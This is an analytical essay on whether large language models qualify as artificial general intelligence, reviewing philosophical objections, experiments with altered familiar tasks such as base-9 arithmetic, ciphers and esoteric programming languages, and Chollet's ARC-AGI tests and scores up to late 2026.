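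The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a similar objection on Daily Nous. He can recognise fruit in a grocery shop at a glance, but he would look harder if he knew that many people had been making imitation fruit. In his view, an inference to the best explanation should use all the available information, so taking account of how a machine came about isn't bias. He would find the inference more plausible for a silicon-based alien, which had presumably evolved, than for a machine built by engineers.

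Some direct evidence shows that similar behaviour can have different causes. Quattrociocchi and colleagues mention pigeons that learned to pick out photographs containing people and could then do the same with new photographs, which hardly shows that they reasoned abstractly. They also describe a comparison in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources and often gave similar final ratings. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident verdicts. This shows that the models judged differently from people, but not that they lacked intelligence, since many people are overconfident too.

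Maudlin also argues, more radically, that no output could ever be enough to establish intelligence. A program that looked up its replies in a table listing a suitable reply to every possible typed input would pass any typed test, and nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table could never exist, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^450 possible messages of 100 tokens, and the visible universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin replies that the size doesn't matter to a point about concepts, and he is right that the table defeats any *definition* of intelligence in terms of output alone. But it does much less to weaken an inference from output to intelligence. A model with billions or even trillions of weights can't hold such a table, so it must use regularities in its training text. Maudlin says LLMs prove that an unintelligent system can be reasonably small, but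 this assumes the point in dispute, that LLMs are unintelligent.

Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature in April, that only people are black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the brain produces thought, so intelligence is the best available explanation of human behaviour. Engineers know that an LLM works by statistically optimising token prediction, and he thinks this explains its behaviour without appeal to intelligence.

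However, someone can know what a network was trained to do without knowing how it does it, just as they can know that a chess program picks the move with the highest score without knowing why it gave up its queen. Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how LLMs' abilities emerged. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, treats "just autocomplete" as a slogan that mistakes a genuine feature of the models for the whole. If neuroscientists ever explained the brain completely, human behaviour would also have a sufficient explanation in a known mechanism, and Vannacci's standard would disqualify people too. He could reply that people would still count because the concept of intelligence came from them, but then the known mechanism would not be what disqualifies the machine.

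Feser rejects the whole idea of competing explanations. Nobody infers from the evidence that the magicians Penn and Teller lack supernatural powers. They use sleight of hand, which can only simulate magic. He argues that computers, similarly, can only simulate thought because they respond to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning. The analogy works if no mechanical process can amount to thinking, but it doesn't support that premise.

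Salvaggio (2026) makes a narrower objection in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. Engineers built LLMs to produce language that looks thoughtful, so he considers it circular to treat such language as evidence of thought. This is a good reason to discount fluency and the Turing test. Like Bender's objection, it doesn't apply to checkable results such as working code, as Salvaggio grants.

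### The main objections and how well the answers work

The comment answers ten objections, many of them in a short paragraph. Critics of LLMs often call them "stochastic parrots", meaning that they recombine patterns from their training text without understanding and must therefore fail on new problems. The natural reply is that LLMs don't fail on such problems. According to Vannacci's *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, the comment relies on LLMs solving new mathematical problems, writing working code and transferring skills between distant fields.

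That is a good answer if the problems were new. In the discussion under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a commenter quoted a paper on AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Four earlier results announced as new turned out to repeat published work, and an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already settled one open problem. According to the quoted paper, any of the questions it answered would have been easy for the right expert. This was a fair warning in early 2026, but models have since proved much harder theorems, so forgotten solutions and easy problems can no longer explain their success in mathematics.

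Other commenters on Leiter Reports said that LLMs can interpolate between examples they have seen but can't extrapolate beyond them. This distinction is clear for points on a line but not for data with many features. Suppose a network has seen 1,000 random examples, and a new case counts as interpolation if each of its features lies between the lowest and highest values in those examples. With n examples, the chance of this for one feature is 1 − 2/(n + 1), or 99.8 percent here. For 1,000 independent features it is 0.998^1000, about 13.5 percent, and for 10,000 it is about one in 500 million. Features of real text aren't independent, so the true odds are less extreme. Even so, almost any new input can count as extrapolation. It is more useful to ask how far a problem lies from the training data, and experiments that alter familiar problems address that question more directly.

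A second group of critics says LLMs have no world model, meaning an internal picture of how things are and how they change. Chen and colleagues reply that a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. By that standard, a model that can correctly predict that a glass will break on tiles but survive on a pillow has, to that extent, a world model. This makes a vague complaint testable, but familiar examples like the glass are weak evidence because people have written about them so often. On Daily Nous, Ali Hasan pointed out that the reply doesn't address Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding them. If Searle is right, correct predictions don't amount to understanding, though they may still amount to competence, which is what the comment's definition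 requires.

LLMs learn largely from words, which leave things out. Brian Leiter gave an example from his own field, law. He said LLMs decide cases more like students than like judges, because judges often have political or practical reasons that they don't put in their written opinions. A commenter replied that this shows ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence. That seems right, since a brilliant reader who had only the opinions would make the same mistake.

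The comment only partly answers the objection that AI systems lack a body. It points out that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it answered questions accurately by radio. This is a strong example against anyone who thinks intelligence requires a body by definition. The comment's other example, the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, is much weaker because Hawking had a body and had grown up using it. Will Conner wrote on Daily Nous that what matters about a body is getting feedback from the world and adapting to it. Daniel Story added that some things people do with their minds involve controlling their movements. If those count as cognitive tasks, a system that can't do them falls short of the comment's own starting definition.

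Chen and colleagues answer the objection about agency better than their critics allow. They concede that LLMs don't form independent goals, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers only when asked. Conner found this answer far too brief. A commenter on Leiter Reports argued that a truly general intelligence must decide for itself what is worth doing when nobody has set it a task. But even the Legg–Hutter measure doesn't require an agent to choose its own purpose, and Lin likewise separates competence at tasks from agency. Another commenter suggested that companies keep their models from developing goals for safety reasons, which would make the lack of goals a product decision rather than a limit of the technology. The Oracle comparison doesn't address the separate question of whether a model can pursue an assigned goal for days without losing track.

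The comment's weakest answer is to the objection that LLMs need vast amounts of text, while children learn a concept from a few examples. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery plays just as well as one who took a single year. This shows that slow learning doesn't make a finished skill worse, but not that learning speed is irrelevant to intelligence. Most people would say that the one-year master has more talent for learning, and Voss and others who shaped the idea of AGI considered the ability to learn the crucial part. A commenter on Leiter Reports likened the whole approach to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing the achievement of flight.

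Finally, LLMs confidently make false statements, known as hallucinations. Like the Noema essay, the comment says that such errors don't rule out intelligence, since people also have false memories and biases. This is correct, but it doesn't address how predictable the errors are. A commenter on Daily Nous noted that a philosophy professor can usually say which of her answers are shaky, and thought that an LLM's errors were much harder to predict. If a system can't identify its own unreliable answers, it is less useful than its average score suggests.

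### Who moved the goalposts?

Believers in AGI often complain that sceptics stop counting a test as soon as a machine passes it. The consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses others of raising the standard towards superintelligence. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* is more neutral, noting that skill with language was long central to the human idea of intelligence, so an observer might say that people must either call chatbots intelligent or change rules they have insisted on for centuries. Johnson reports a related complaint from those who wrote the comment, who think industry leaders demand perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, which nobody demands of an individual person.

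It is fair to change a test if it has a defect that can be described without mentioning who passed. A school that finds pupils passing its French exam by memorising twenty sentences, for example, should write a new exam. The Turing test has such defects. A chatbot from the 1960s fooled nearly a quarter of the judges, and a change of persona doubled a model's score. These would be good reasons to distrust the test even if GPT-4.5 had failed it. Turing also may not have meant it as a test of general intelligence. Kenny Easwaran pointed out on Daily Nous that Turing's paper asks whether machines can think, and uses the word "intelligence" only once after the title.

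Sceptics are evasively moving the goalposts when they reject a test only because a machine has passed it, or when they set a new standard that most people would fail, such as never making a mistake. A sceptic can avoid this by saying in advance what would count as AGI. Marcus did so in 2022, when he asked for reliability comparable to a person's, and he was still asking for reliability in 2026. Maudlin hasn't moved the goalposts either, since the look-up table is an old objection. But when another commenter asked whether good enough performance could ever convince him, he said that output alone could not. His position is consistent, and no future model could refute it by doing more tasks.

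Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that the people announcing AGI's arrival are the ones who moved the goalposts, by replacing the term's original meaning of robust, flexible competence in new situations with broad success on benchmarks. New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026) reproduces a short version of the argument by Valerio Capraro, one of the three, who calls the change a shift from generalisation and reliability to "behavioral alignment with benchmarks". They have a good case for Voss and Goertzel, but breadth has been one of the term's meanings since Gubrud first used it, so there was never a single standard to change.

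The comment's tiers are clear enough that a model could fail them, unlike many definitions of AGI. The problem is that they were published in February 2026, when, by the comment's own account, the best models had already passed the two tiers it treats as sufficient.

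## Experiments on whether breadth comes from the training data

Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that the SAT, the bar exam and similar tests can't distinguish a system that regurgitates its training data from one that learns flexibly. Goertzel and others base a general argument against the AGI claims on this point. Since 2023, researchers have tested that argument by altering familiar tasks and checking whether models can still do them.

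### The closed-scope argument

Goertzel (2023) called language models narrow AI in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, despite their enormous range. They don't look narrow, he wrote, because "the scope of their narrowness is actually broad compared to any individual human mind". He suggested "closed-scope" as a clearer term for a system that handles a fixed set of tasks and can't apply what it has learned to very different ones. For a language model, he thought, the set is some part of what people had demonstrated on the internet by the time the developers collected the training text. People keep adding to the set, and the internet now explains how to do many things that nobody knew how to do a century ago.

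If Goertzel is right, a model can look general on nearly every test without being general, because tests cover the same subjects as the rest of what people write. Suppose, hypothetically, that 95 percent of a test's questions closely resemble something in the training text, and that two models each answer 90 percent of those correctly. On the remaining, unfamiliar questions, one model gets 5 percent right and the other gets 85 percent. Their total scores would be close, at about 86 and 90 percent, but a test with only unfamiliar questions would give them 5 and 85 percent.

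Goertzel thought that language models could become a significant part of an AGI, but that improving them bit by bit would not produce human-level AGI with any realistic amount of computing power. He hasn't changed his mind much, judging by his remark to Musser in 2026 that Astra lacks a creative spark. Bach's objection to systems that need the entire internet is related but separate, because a model could generalise very well and still need far too much text to learn to do so.

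The closed-scope argument predicts that if a model's skill depends on the familiar form of a task, its score should fall when someone makes the task unfamiliar without making it harder. If the model has learned the general procedure instead, its score should hardly change. Without a prediction made in advance, the argument can easily become circular, because whenever a model succeeds at a strange task, a critic can say that something similar must have been online.

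### New questions of a familiar kind

The easiest way to test for contamination is to write new questions of the same type. Soon after GPT-4 came out, the engineer Horace He reported that it could solve easy programming-contest problems published before its training cutoff but not recent ones. This looks like contamination, though the two sets of problems were small and may also have differed in difficulty.

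*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites a more careful comparison between GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and GSM1k, a similar set that models could not have seen. Some models did up to 8 percent worse on GSM1k. In another study the paper cites, reordering the multiple-choice answers on MMLU, a broad exam, lowered accuracy by up to 13 percent. Newer tests such as LiveCodeBench continually add new problems to guard against contamination.

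A gap of 8 percent can change which company's model ranks first, but most of the score remains, so the models had not simply memorised the answers. Still, the new problems were school mathematics, which is a familiar kind of problem, so these results provide little evidence for or against Goertzel's claim.

### Changing one rule

A counterfactual task is a familiar task with one rule changed, so that remembered answers no longer work. Take the sum 27 + 62. In ordinary base 10 the answer is 89. In base 9 there are only the digits 0 to 8, and the sum goes like this:

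1. Add the right-hand digits: 7 + 2 makes nine, which in base 9 means writing 0 and carrying 1.
2. Add the left-hand digits and the carried 1: 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, so write 0 and carry 1.
3. The answer is 100.

Anyone who understands carrying can add in base 9 after a short explanation, because only the point at which to carry has changed. A system that had only memorized many base 10 sums would tend to answer 89, which contains a digit that base 9 doesn't have.

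Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested GPT-4 and three other models on eleven tasks, each in its usual form and with a changed rule. They also asked an easy question about each new rule, such as which number follows another in base 9, to check that the model had understood it. The table gives some of GPT-4's scores when prompted to think step by step.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual version (%) | Changed version (%) |
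|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 |
| Working out what a program does | Lists start at position 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 |
| Placing objects on a map | North and south swapped | 98.0 | 71.0 |
| Placing objects on a map | Whole map turned by 180 degrees | 98.0 | 9.0 |
| Drawing conclusions from premises | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops trade places | 87.8 | 53.6 |
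| Drawing objects with code | Upside down | 86.0 | 51.0 |

GPT-4 answered an easy question about the rules of base 9 correctly 90 percent of the time and one about the turned map every time, so confusion about the rules explains little of the drop. When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn, as Bubeck had, but upside down or rotated, it struggled to draw anything meaningful, although it understood the instruction.

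In the arithmetic task, familiarity with a base mattered more than its closeness to base 10. All the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. GPT-4 added four-digit numbers correctly 83.4 percent of the time in base 10 but only 14.6 percent of the time in base 9. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, far more than GPT-4 is likely to have seen added up, so it had probably learned a real procedure for addition, but one that worked much better in base 10.

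Wu and colleagues also put worked examples in the prompt. With sixteen of them, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 38.6 to 88.4 percent in base 9 and from 60.2 to 99.9 percent in base 8. The team stressed that a gap remained in base 9 and that further examples seemed to help less and less. But Goertzel describes narrow AI as software that people generally have to reprogram or reconfigure when its task changes a little. Sixteen examples are a very light reconfiguration, and with them GPT-4 picked up most of the new skill without changing its weights.

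The changed versions may also be slightly harder. The team acknowledged that sums in base 9 have more digits on average and that base 11 needs an extra digit to represent ten. Added difficulty can't explain the programming result, because several widely used languages do start their lists at position 1. But the scores could also overstate GPT-4's flexibility, since some of the changed tasks, such as rotated drawings, probably appear online too.

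### Likely and unlikely answers

A cleaner test keeps the rule the same and changes only the answer. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) did this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW. Decoding means counting back the same number of places, which is no harder when the message is nonsense.

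The title of "Embers of Autoregression" is a reply to the "Sparks" report. Autoregression is next-word prediction, and McCoy and colleagues expected it to leave traces in everything a language model does. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of hidden messages correctly when they were ordinary sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" Accuracy fell to 13 percent when the messages were jumbles such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 seems to have filled in what it couldn't work out with the most likely text.

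The size of the shift made an even bigger difference. Writers often use a shift of 1 to explain shift ciphers, Julius Caesar used 3, and people on online forums use 13 to hide things like spoilers. With ordinary sentences, GPT-4 scored 82 percent for a shift of 1 and 76 percent for a shift of 3, but only 2 percent for a shift of 2. Difficulty can't explain the drop, because a shift of 2 should be no easier than 1 and no harder than 3. In one example with a shift of 12, the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4 answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

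Other tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 76 percent accuracy, and from the second letters with 3 percent. McCoy and colleagues also asked it to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and it was right a third of the time. It was never right when they asked it to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

These are some of the best results for the closed-scope argument, because the unfamiliar versions were no harder. GPT-4 could also spell 99.9 percent of a sample of words, so poor spelling didn't cause the failures. But McCoy and colleagues acknowledged that earlier work had greatly improved performance on a similar acronym task by getting the model to write out its steps. Some of the failures might have come from answering without writing out those steps.

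### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Unlike these experiments, one by Mitchell and Martha Lewis compared the models with people, using letter puzzles. For example, if abcd changes to abce, ijkl should change to ijkm, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Taylor Webb and colleagues had reported that GPT-3 solved puzzles like this about as well as university students. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, printed the new order in the question, and gave the puzzles to people and to several GPT models. People still did well, but the models' scores fell sharply.

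Webb's group replied that the models had trouble with counting places in a list rather than with seeing the analogy. When GPT-4 could write and run code to do the counting, it solved the puzzles about as well as people. The reply is convincing on analogies, since the code only found the next letter and GPT-4 still had to work out what to do with it. But Webb's group thereby concedes another limitation, since a person doesn't need a computer to find the next letter in a printed list.

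### What reasoning models changed

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested it on many of their old tasks. It was 100 percent accurate at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9 percent accurate at forming them from the second letters, which GPT-4 had almost always got wrong. Across five kinds of task, o1 did about equally well on the common and rare versions.

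The gap came back when the tasks got harder. o1 had little trouble sorting words into reverse alphabetical order, but when all the words began with the letter *i*, it did noticeably worse at this than at ordinary sorting. Its accuracy also still depended on how likely the answer was. On ciphers, it ranged from 92 percent for the most likely messages to 47 percent for the least likely.

McCoy and colleagues also counted the tokens that o1 used while working. It used far more for the rare kinds of cipher and acronym than for the common ones. Its accuracy was nearly the same on both, so accuracy scores alone don't show this difference.

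They suggest that the bias towards likely text may enter while a model writes out its steps. They cite *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, in which probability also affected models that decoded ciphers step by step.

The o1 results weaken the closed-scope argument considerably. If GPT-4 had failed at second-letter acronyms because they lay outside a fixed set of tasks, writing out the steps should not have helped so much. A critic could answer that OpenAI may have trained o1 on similar puzzles, in which case the set of tasks would be larger but still fixed. McCoy and colleagues couldn't rule this out because OpenAI hadn't published the details of o1's training.

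### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published by Apple researchers in June 2025, compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on puzzles that could be made steadily larger. The puzzles used stacked disks, checkers, blocks or a river crossing. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest, both kinds scored zero. The researchers concluded that reasoning models fail at larger sizes than ordinary models but have the same fundamental limits.

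*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that appeared within weeks, attributes the failures to limits on how much a model can write, some puzzles that had no solution, and the use of solution length as a measure of difficulty. One of its two authors credits Claude Opus, a language model, with most of the writing. The objection about length is easy to check for the disk puzzle, usually called the Tower of Hanoi. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen, but the rule for choosing a move is the same throughout.

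If a model makes each move correctly 99.9 percent of the time and can't repair a mistake, its probability of finishing the ten-disk puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves, is 0.999^1023, or about 36 percent. For fifteen disks, which take 32,767 moves, the probability is less than one in a hundred trillion. A score of zero can therefore come from a small, constant error rate, without any sudden loss of reasoning ability. A person writing out all 32,767 moves by hand would almost certainly make a mistake too.

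Reliability over thousands of steps is useful, and the Apple results are fair evidence that the models of 2025 lacked it. But the results have little bearing on whether breadth comes from the training data, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise and adding disks makes it longer without making it less familiar.

### Unfamiliar programming languages

More recent experiments again test models on unfamiliar material. Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 short programming problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing sequence in a list, and asked models to solve them in languages invented as jokes or curiosities. Brainfuck has eight commands that operate on a strip of memory. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, and ignores all other characters. Shakespeare programs look like plays. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, about 685,000 projects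 are labeled Python, compared with about 2,000 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare.

The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. No model solved more than 11.2 percent in any of the strange languages, even when Sharma and Chopra supplied the documentation and let the models revise their programs after seeing errors, and none solved a problem in those languages above the easiest of four levels. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by an average of only 0.8 percentage points, much less than examples had helped GPT-4 in base 9.

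The type of mistake also depended on how rare the language was. In Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 usually wrote valid programs, but they often did the wrong thing. In Whitespace and the even more obscure Unlambda, nearly all of its programs were invalid.

This comparison isn't a fair test of the closed-scope argument, although the results seem to fit it very well. The designers of these languages deliberately made them awkward, so a Brainfuck program is both harder to write and less familiar than a Python program. Professional programmers would also do badly if they had to write one in a text box without being able to test it.

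Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, tested models on the same problems in four of the languages but changed the harness, the software that controls a model's inputs, memory and available actions. The models could now edit files, run programs without limit, keep useful code from one problem to the next, and submit up to three answers. GPT-5.4's score rose from almost zero to an average of 99.7 percent.

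The strongest models succeeded by writing Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code, instead of writing it directly. Sharma and colleagues had not suggested this method. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated a 24,500-character Brainfuck program, which passed every test.

When the researchers banned this method, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Opus solved 27 instead of 64. A critic could object that the models were using a familiar language to avoid an unfamiliar one, which is true in a sense, but the method works only if the Python program correctly captures how Brainfuck behaves. Human programmers also build tools to avoid writing low-level code by hand. Even under the ban, GPT-5.4 solved about 36 percent of the problems, compared with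 6 percent at best in the earlier experiment.

Weaker models didn't adapt nearly as well. Sharma and colleagues gave some of them a written description of the winning method, which made little difference. They then provided a library of working Python parts that contained no solutions to the problems. With the library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 64 Brainfuck problems, up from 12, but Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 7, up from 4. This suggests that Sonnet could use the parts but not build them, and that Haiku could do neither.

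The comparison between models partly supports the critics. On SWE-Bench Verified, a standard test of real problems from popular Python projects, GPT-5.4 scored 78.2 percent and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 scored 76.8. In the unfamiliar languages, GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7 and Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3. Two systems can therefore look equally capable on familiar work when one adapts far better than the other. But the same results count against the claim that language models in general have closed scope, because GPT-5.4 is a language model and it adapted.

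### Tests with invented facts

Familiar facts may help a model as much as familiar tasks do. *MemoReason* (September 2026) tests this by pairing documents about real things with invented ones built from the same templates. The document structure and question logic are the same in both, but a model can't use prior knowledge to answer questions about the invented things. Models did worse on the invented documents. This is a better comparison than in some earlier work, which used unrelated sets of questions for real and invented material, so differences in scores could have come from difficulty rather than unfamiliarity.

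*The Illusion of What If* (2026) asks models to work out the consequences of imaginary changes to the world. Of the six models tested, GPT-5.5 scored highest with 64.6, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. All six did better on scenarios about science and technology, where stable laws govern what happens, than on others. The scores are hard to interpret without matching questions about the real world. Historians and economists disagree about the causes of real events, so a low score on imaginary ones may only mean that the questions are hard.

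GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are older than Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games with the standard harness, and 99.9 percent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. These results led Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, to accept that the model builds symbolic models of new environments, which he had long said AI needed. He calls the robustness of this ability "THE key question" and expects plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

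### Are people any different?

Defenders of language models can reply to all these experiments that people also do worse on unfamiliar tasks. Most people, for example, would add more slowly and make more mistakes in base 9. Wu and colleagues accepted that this might happen under time pressure, but expected people to succeed if they had enough time to think and correct themselves. They borrowed a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what someone can do in principle, and performance, which is what they do on a given occasion.

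They didn't test any people, and the distinction turned out to support the case for the models as well. GPT-4 failed at second-letter acronyms, but o1, which had more room to reason, almost never did, though it took longer than with ordinary acronyms, as a person would. The failures on shuffled alphabets are harder to excuse this way, because people handled them and the GPT models of the time didn't.

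People also owe much of their breadth to what others have taught them. The cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan told Scientific American that schoolchildren now learn programming and calculus, which were beyond almost anyone a few centuries ago. He doesn't think this makes them more intelligent than their ancestors, since they were born after other people had worked these things out. Discounting breadth that comes from culture would mean discounting most human breadth too.

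Lupyan's point weakens Goertzel's argument about the past century, because Goertzel compares a single model with all of humanity. Almost no one alive in 1926 could have individually invented much of what the internet now explains. People did invent it, though, and a system that could only repeat its training text never would. Models can do more than repeat their training text, since they have proved new theorems. Lupyan's point is a weaker answer to Bach, because a child also learns from other people but needs far less text than a language model does.

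A lower score also doesn't mean that a model has learned nothing general. Wu and colleagues considered reasoning and reciting to be ends of a continuum, and found that models which did well on the usual tasks tended to do well on the changed ones too. A rough way to place a result on that continuum is to work out how much of the skill survived the change:

share kept = (changed score − chance) / (usual score − chance)

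Chance here means the score from guessing, which is practically zero for sums, so GPT-4 kept 38.6/98.2, or about 39 percent, of its skill at addition when it moved to base 9. With sixteen examples, it kept about 88 percent. Half of the chess openings were legal, so guessing gives 50 percent, and GPT-4 kept only 3.6 of its 37.8 points above chance, or about 10 percent. Even 10 percent may be too high, because with 400 openings luck alone typically moves a score by about 2.5 points, which makes GPT-4's 53.6 percent hard to tell from guessing. GPT-4's skill at addition was partly general, but there's little sign that its knowledge of chess openings was.

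## Tests of learning unfamiliar tasks: ARC-AGI

Most of what a model has read about chess still applies when the knights and bishops are swapped. A more direct test of learning uses newly invented tasks and measures how much practice a system needs before it can do them. François Chollet designed such a test in 2019, while working at Google. ARC Prize, a nonprofit he founded with Mike Knoop, has since extended it into a series called ARC-AGI. In March 2026 the leading models scored below 1 percent on the newest version, ARC-AGI-3. Six months later, Astra achieved a near-perfect result.

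### How developers can buy skill

Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a high score on a task developers know in advance is weak evidence of intelligence, because they can raise the score by building their own knowledge of the task into the program or by giving it more training data. He describes a program that stores situations from a video game along with a good action for each. In a new situation, it repeats the action stored with the most similar one. With enough stored situations, it could play almost any video game well, but it would be no better at learning a new game.

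His real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could play only a restricted version, with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet also answers those who say that critics moved the goalposts when a computer won at chess. He argues that skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person, because nobody is born knowing the game and a strong player must have been good at learning. A machine may have become strong in some other way, in which case its skill mostly reflects the intelligence of its engineers. He concludes that no single skill demonstrates intelligence in a machine, unless the skill is learning a broad range of new tasks.

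### The formula

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. In simplified form, his formula is

intelligence = average over all tasks of [ value × skill × difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

A solution to a task is a program that does it well enough, and its length in bits serves as the unit of information, much as in the Legg–Hutter measure. The terms are

- value: how much the people choosing the tasks care about each one;
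- skill: the level the system reaches after practice;
- difficulty: the share of the shortest solution that someone would still have to write if they already had the untrained system and the shortest program that handles every practice example, from 0 to 1;
- priors: the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts to practise, from 0 to 1;
- experience: the relevant and new information that the system receives during practice, as a multiple of the solution's length.

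The full formula also accounts for different possible courses of practice, so a system that reaches the required skill only some of the time scores lower.

Suppose three systems learn the same new card game, which has a value of 1, and all reach a skill of 0.8. An ordinary test would rank them equal.

| System | Skill | Difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
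| Slow learner | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| System with the game mostly built in | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

By this measure, the quick learner is five times as intelligent as the slow one, which has the same skill and priors but needed more experience. The slow learner's experience can exceed 1 because information it fails to absorb counts again when it reappears. The third system started with 90 percent of the solution, so its difficulty is at most 10 percent. Built-in knowledge therefore lowers the result both by reducing the numerator and by increasing the denominator.

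Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula for a real system, which is also true of the Legg–Hutter measure, but his formula includes what a system knew beforehand and theirs does not. He also rejects their single scale for all possible environments. He thinks people are specialists too. For example, they are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest. He would therefore test machines on the range of tasks that matter to people.

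*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary, accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive idea reduces to it. Chollet presents his definition as one useful choice among several valid ones and doesn't claim that it captures the whole idea. He also agrees that task performance is the right measure when someone only wants the task done.

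### A grid puzzle and a game without instructions

Chollet's original test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), has 1,000 puzzles. Each shows about three pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids. In one puzzle, the "before" grid contains a diagonal line and a red obstacle, and in the "after" grid the line continues until it hits the obstacle and rebounds. The test-taker then gets a new "before" grid and has to draw the matching "after" grid, with its size and every cell correct. Chollet allowed three attempts.

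The puzzles use no words and require no schooling. They draw on knowledge about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry, which Chollet considers inborn, following a theory in developmental psychology. Every puzzle has its own rule, and he kept 200 puzzles secret so that developers couldn't solve them first and write the answers into a program.

He also listed the test's weaknesses. Nobody had shown that success at ARC predicted success at anything else, and the puzzles might overlap enough to allow shortcuts. Marking answers only right or wrong revealed little about how a system learned. He suggested an interactive version that would measure how much feedback a test-taker needed to solve a task reliably.

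ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize (2026) launched on March 25, comes close to that suggestion. It consists of small turn-based games with no stated rules or goal. After each action, a model receives only a text version of the new screen and the level number. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player has to work out by trial and error how to move, how fighting works, how the patrols behave and how to finish a level.

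The score depends on how many actions a model uses compared with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. If that median is 40 and a model takes 80, the model has needed twice as much experience of the level. Action counts are therefore a rough stand-in for the experience term in Chollet's formula.

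ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games. This means that people have solved every game, not that a typical person solves them all. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the 25 public games.

### Scores up to December 2026

In 2019 Chollet thought no existing machine-learning technique could make meaningful progress on his puzzles. OpenAI's reasoning system o3-preview made such progress in December 2024. ARC Prize (2025) said such systems had gone "from zero to one" on fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, but were highly inefficient. In March 2025 it released harder puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, on which language models without extra reasoning scored zero.

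ARC Prize also runs competitions for open-source programs that work offline with limited computing power. The best 2025 entry solved 24.03 percent of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that ARC Prize named Yi-Chia Chen the winner on December 4, 2026, with a score of 91.25 percent. Three other teams passed 85 percent. Chen's was the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Commercial models, which don't face the same limits, have done slightly better. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

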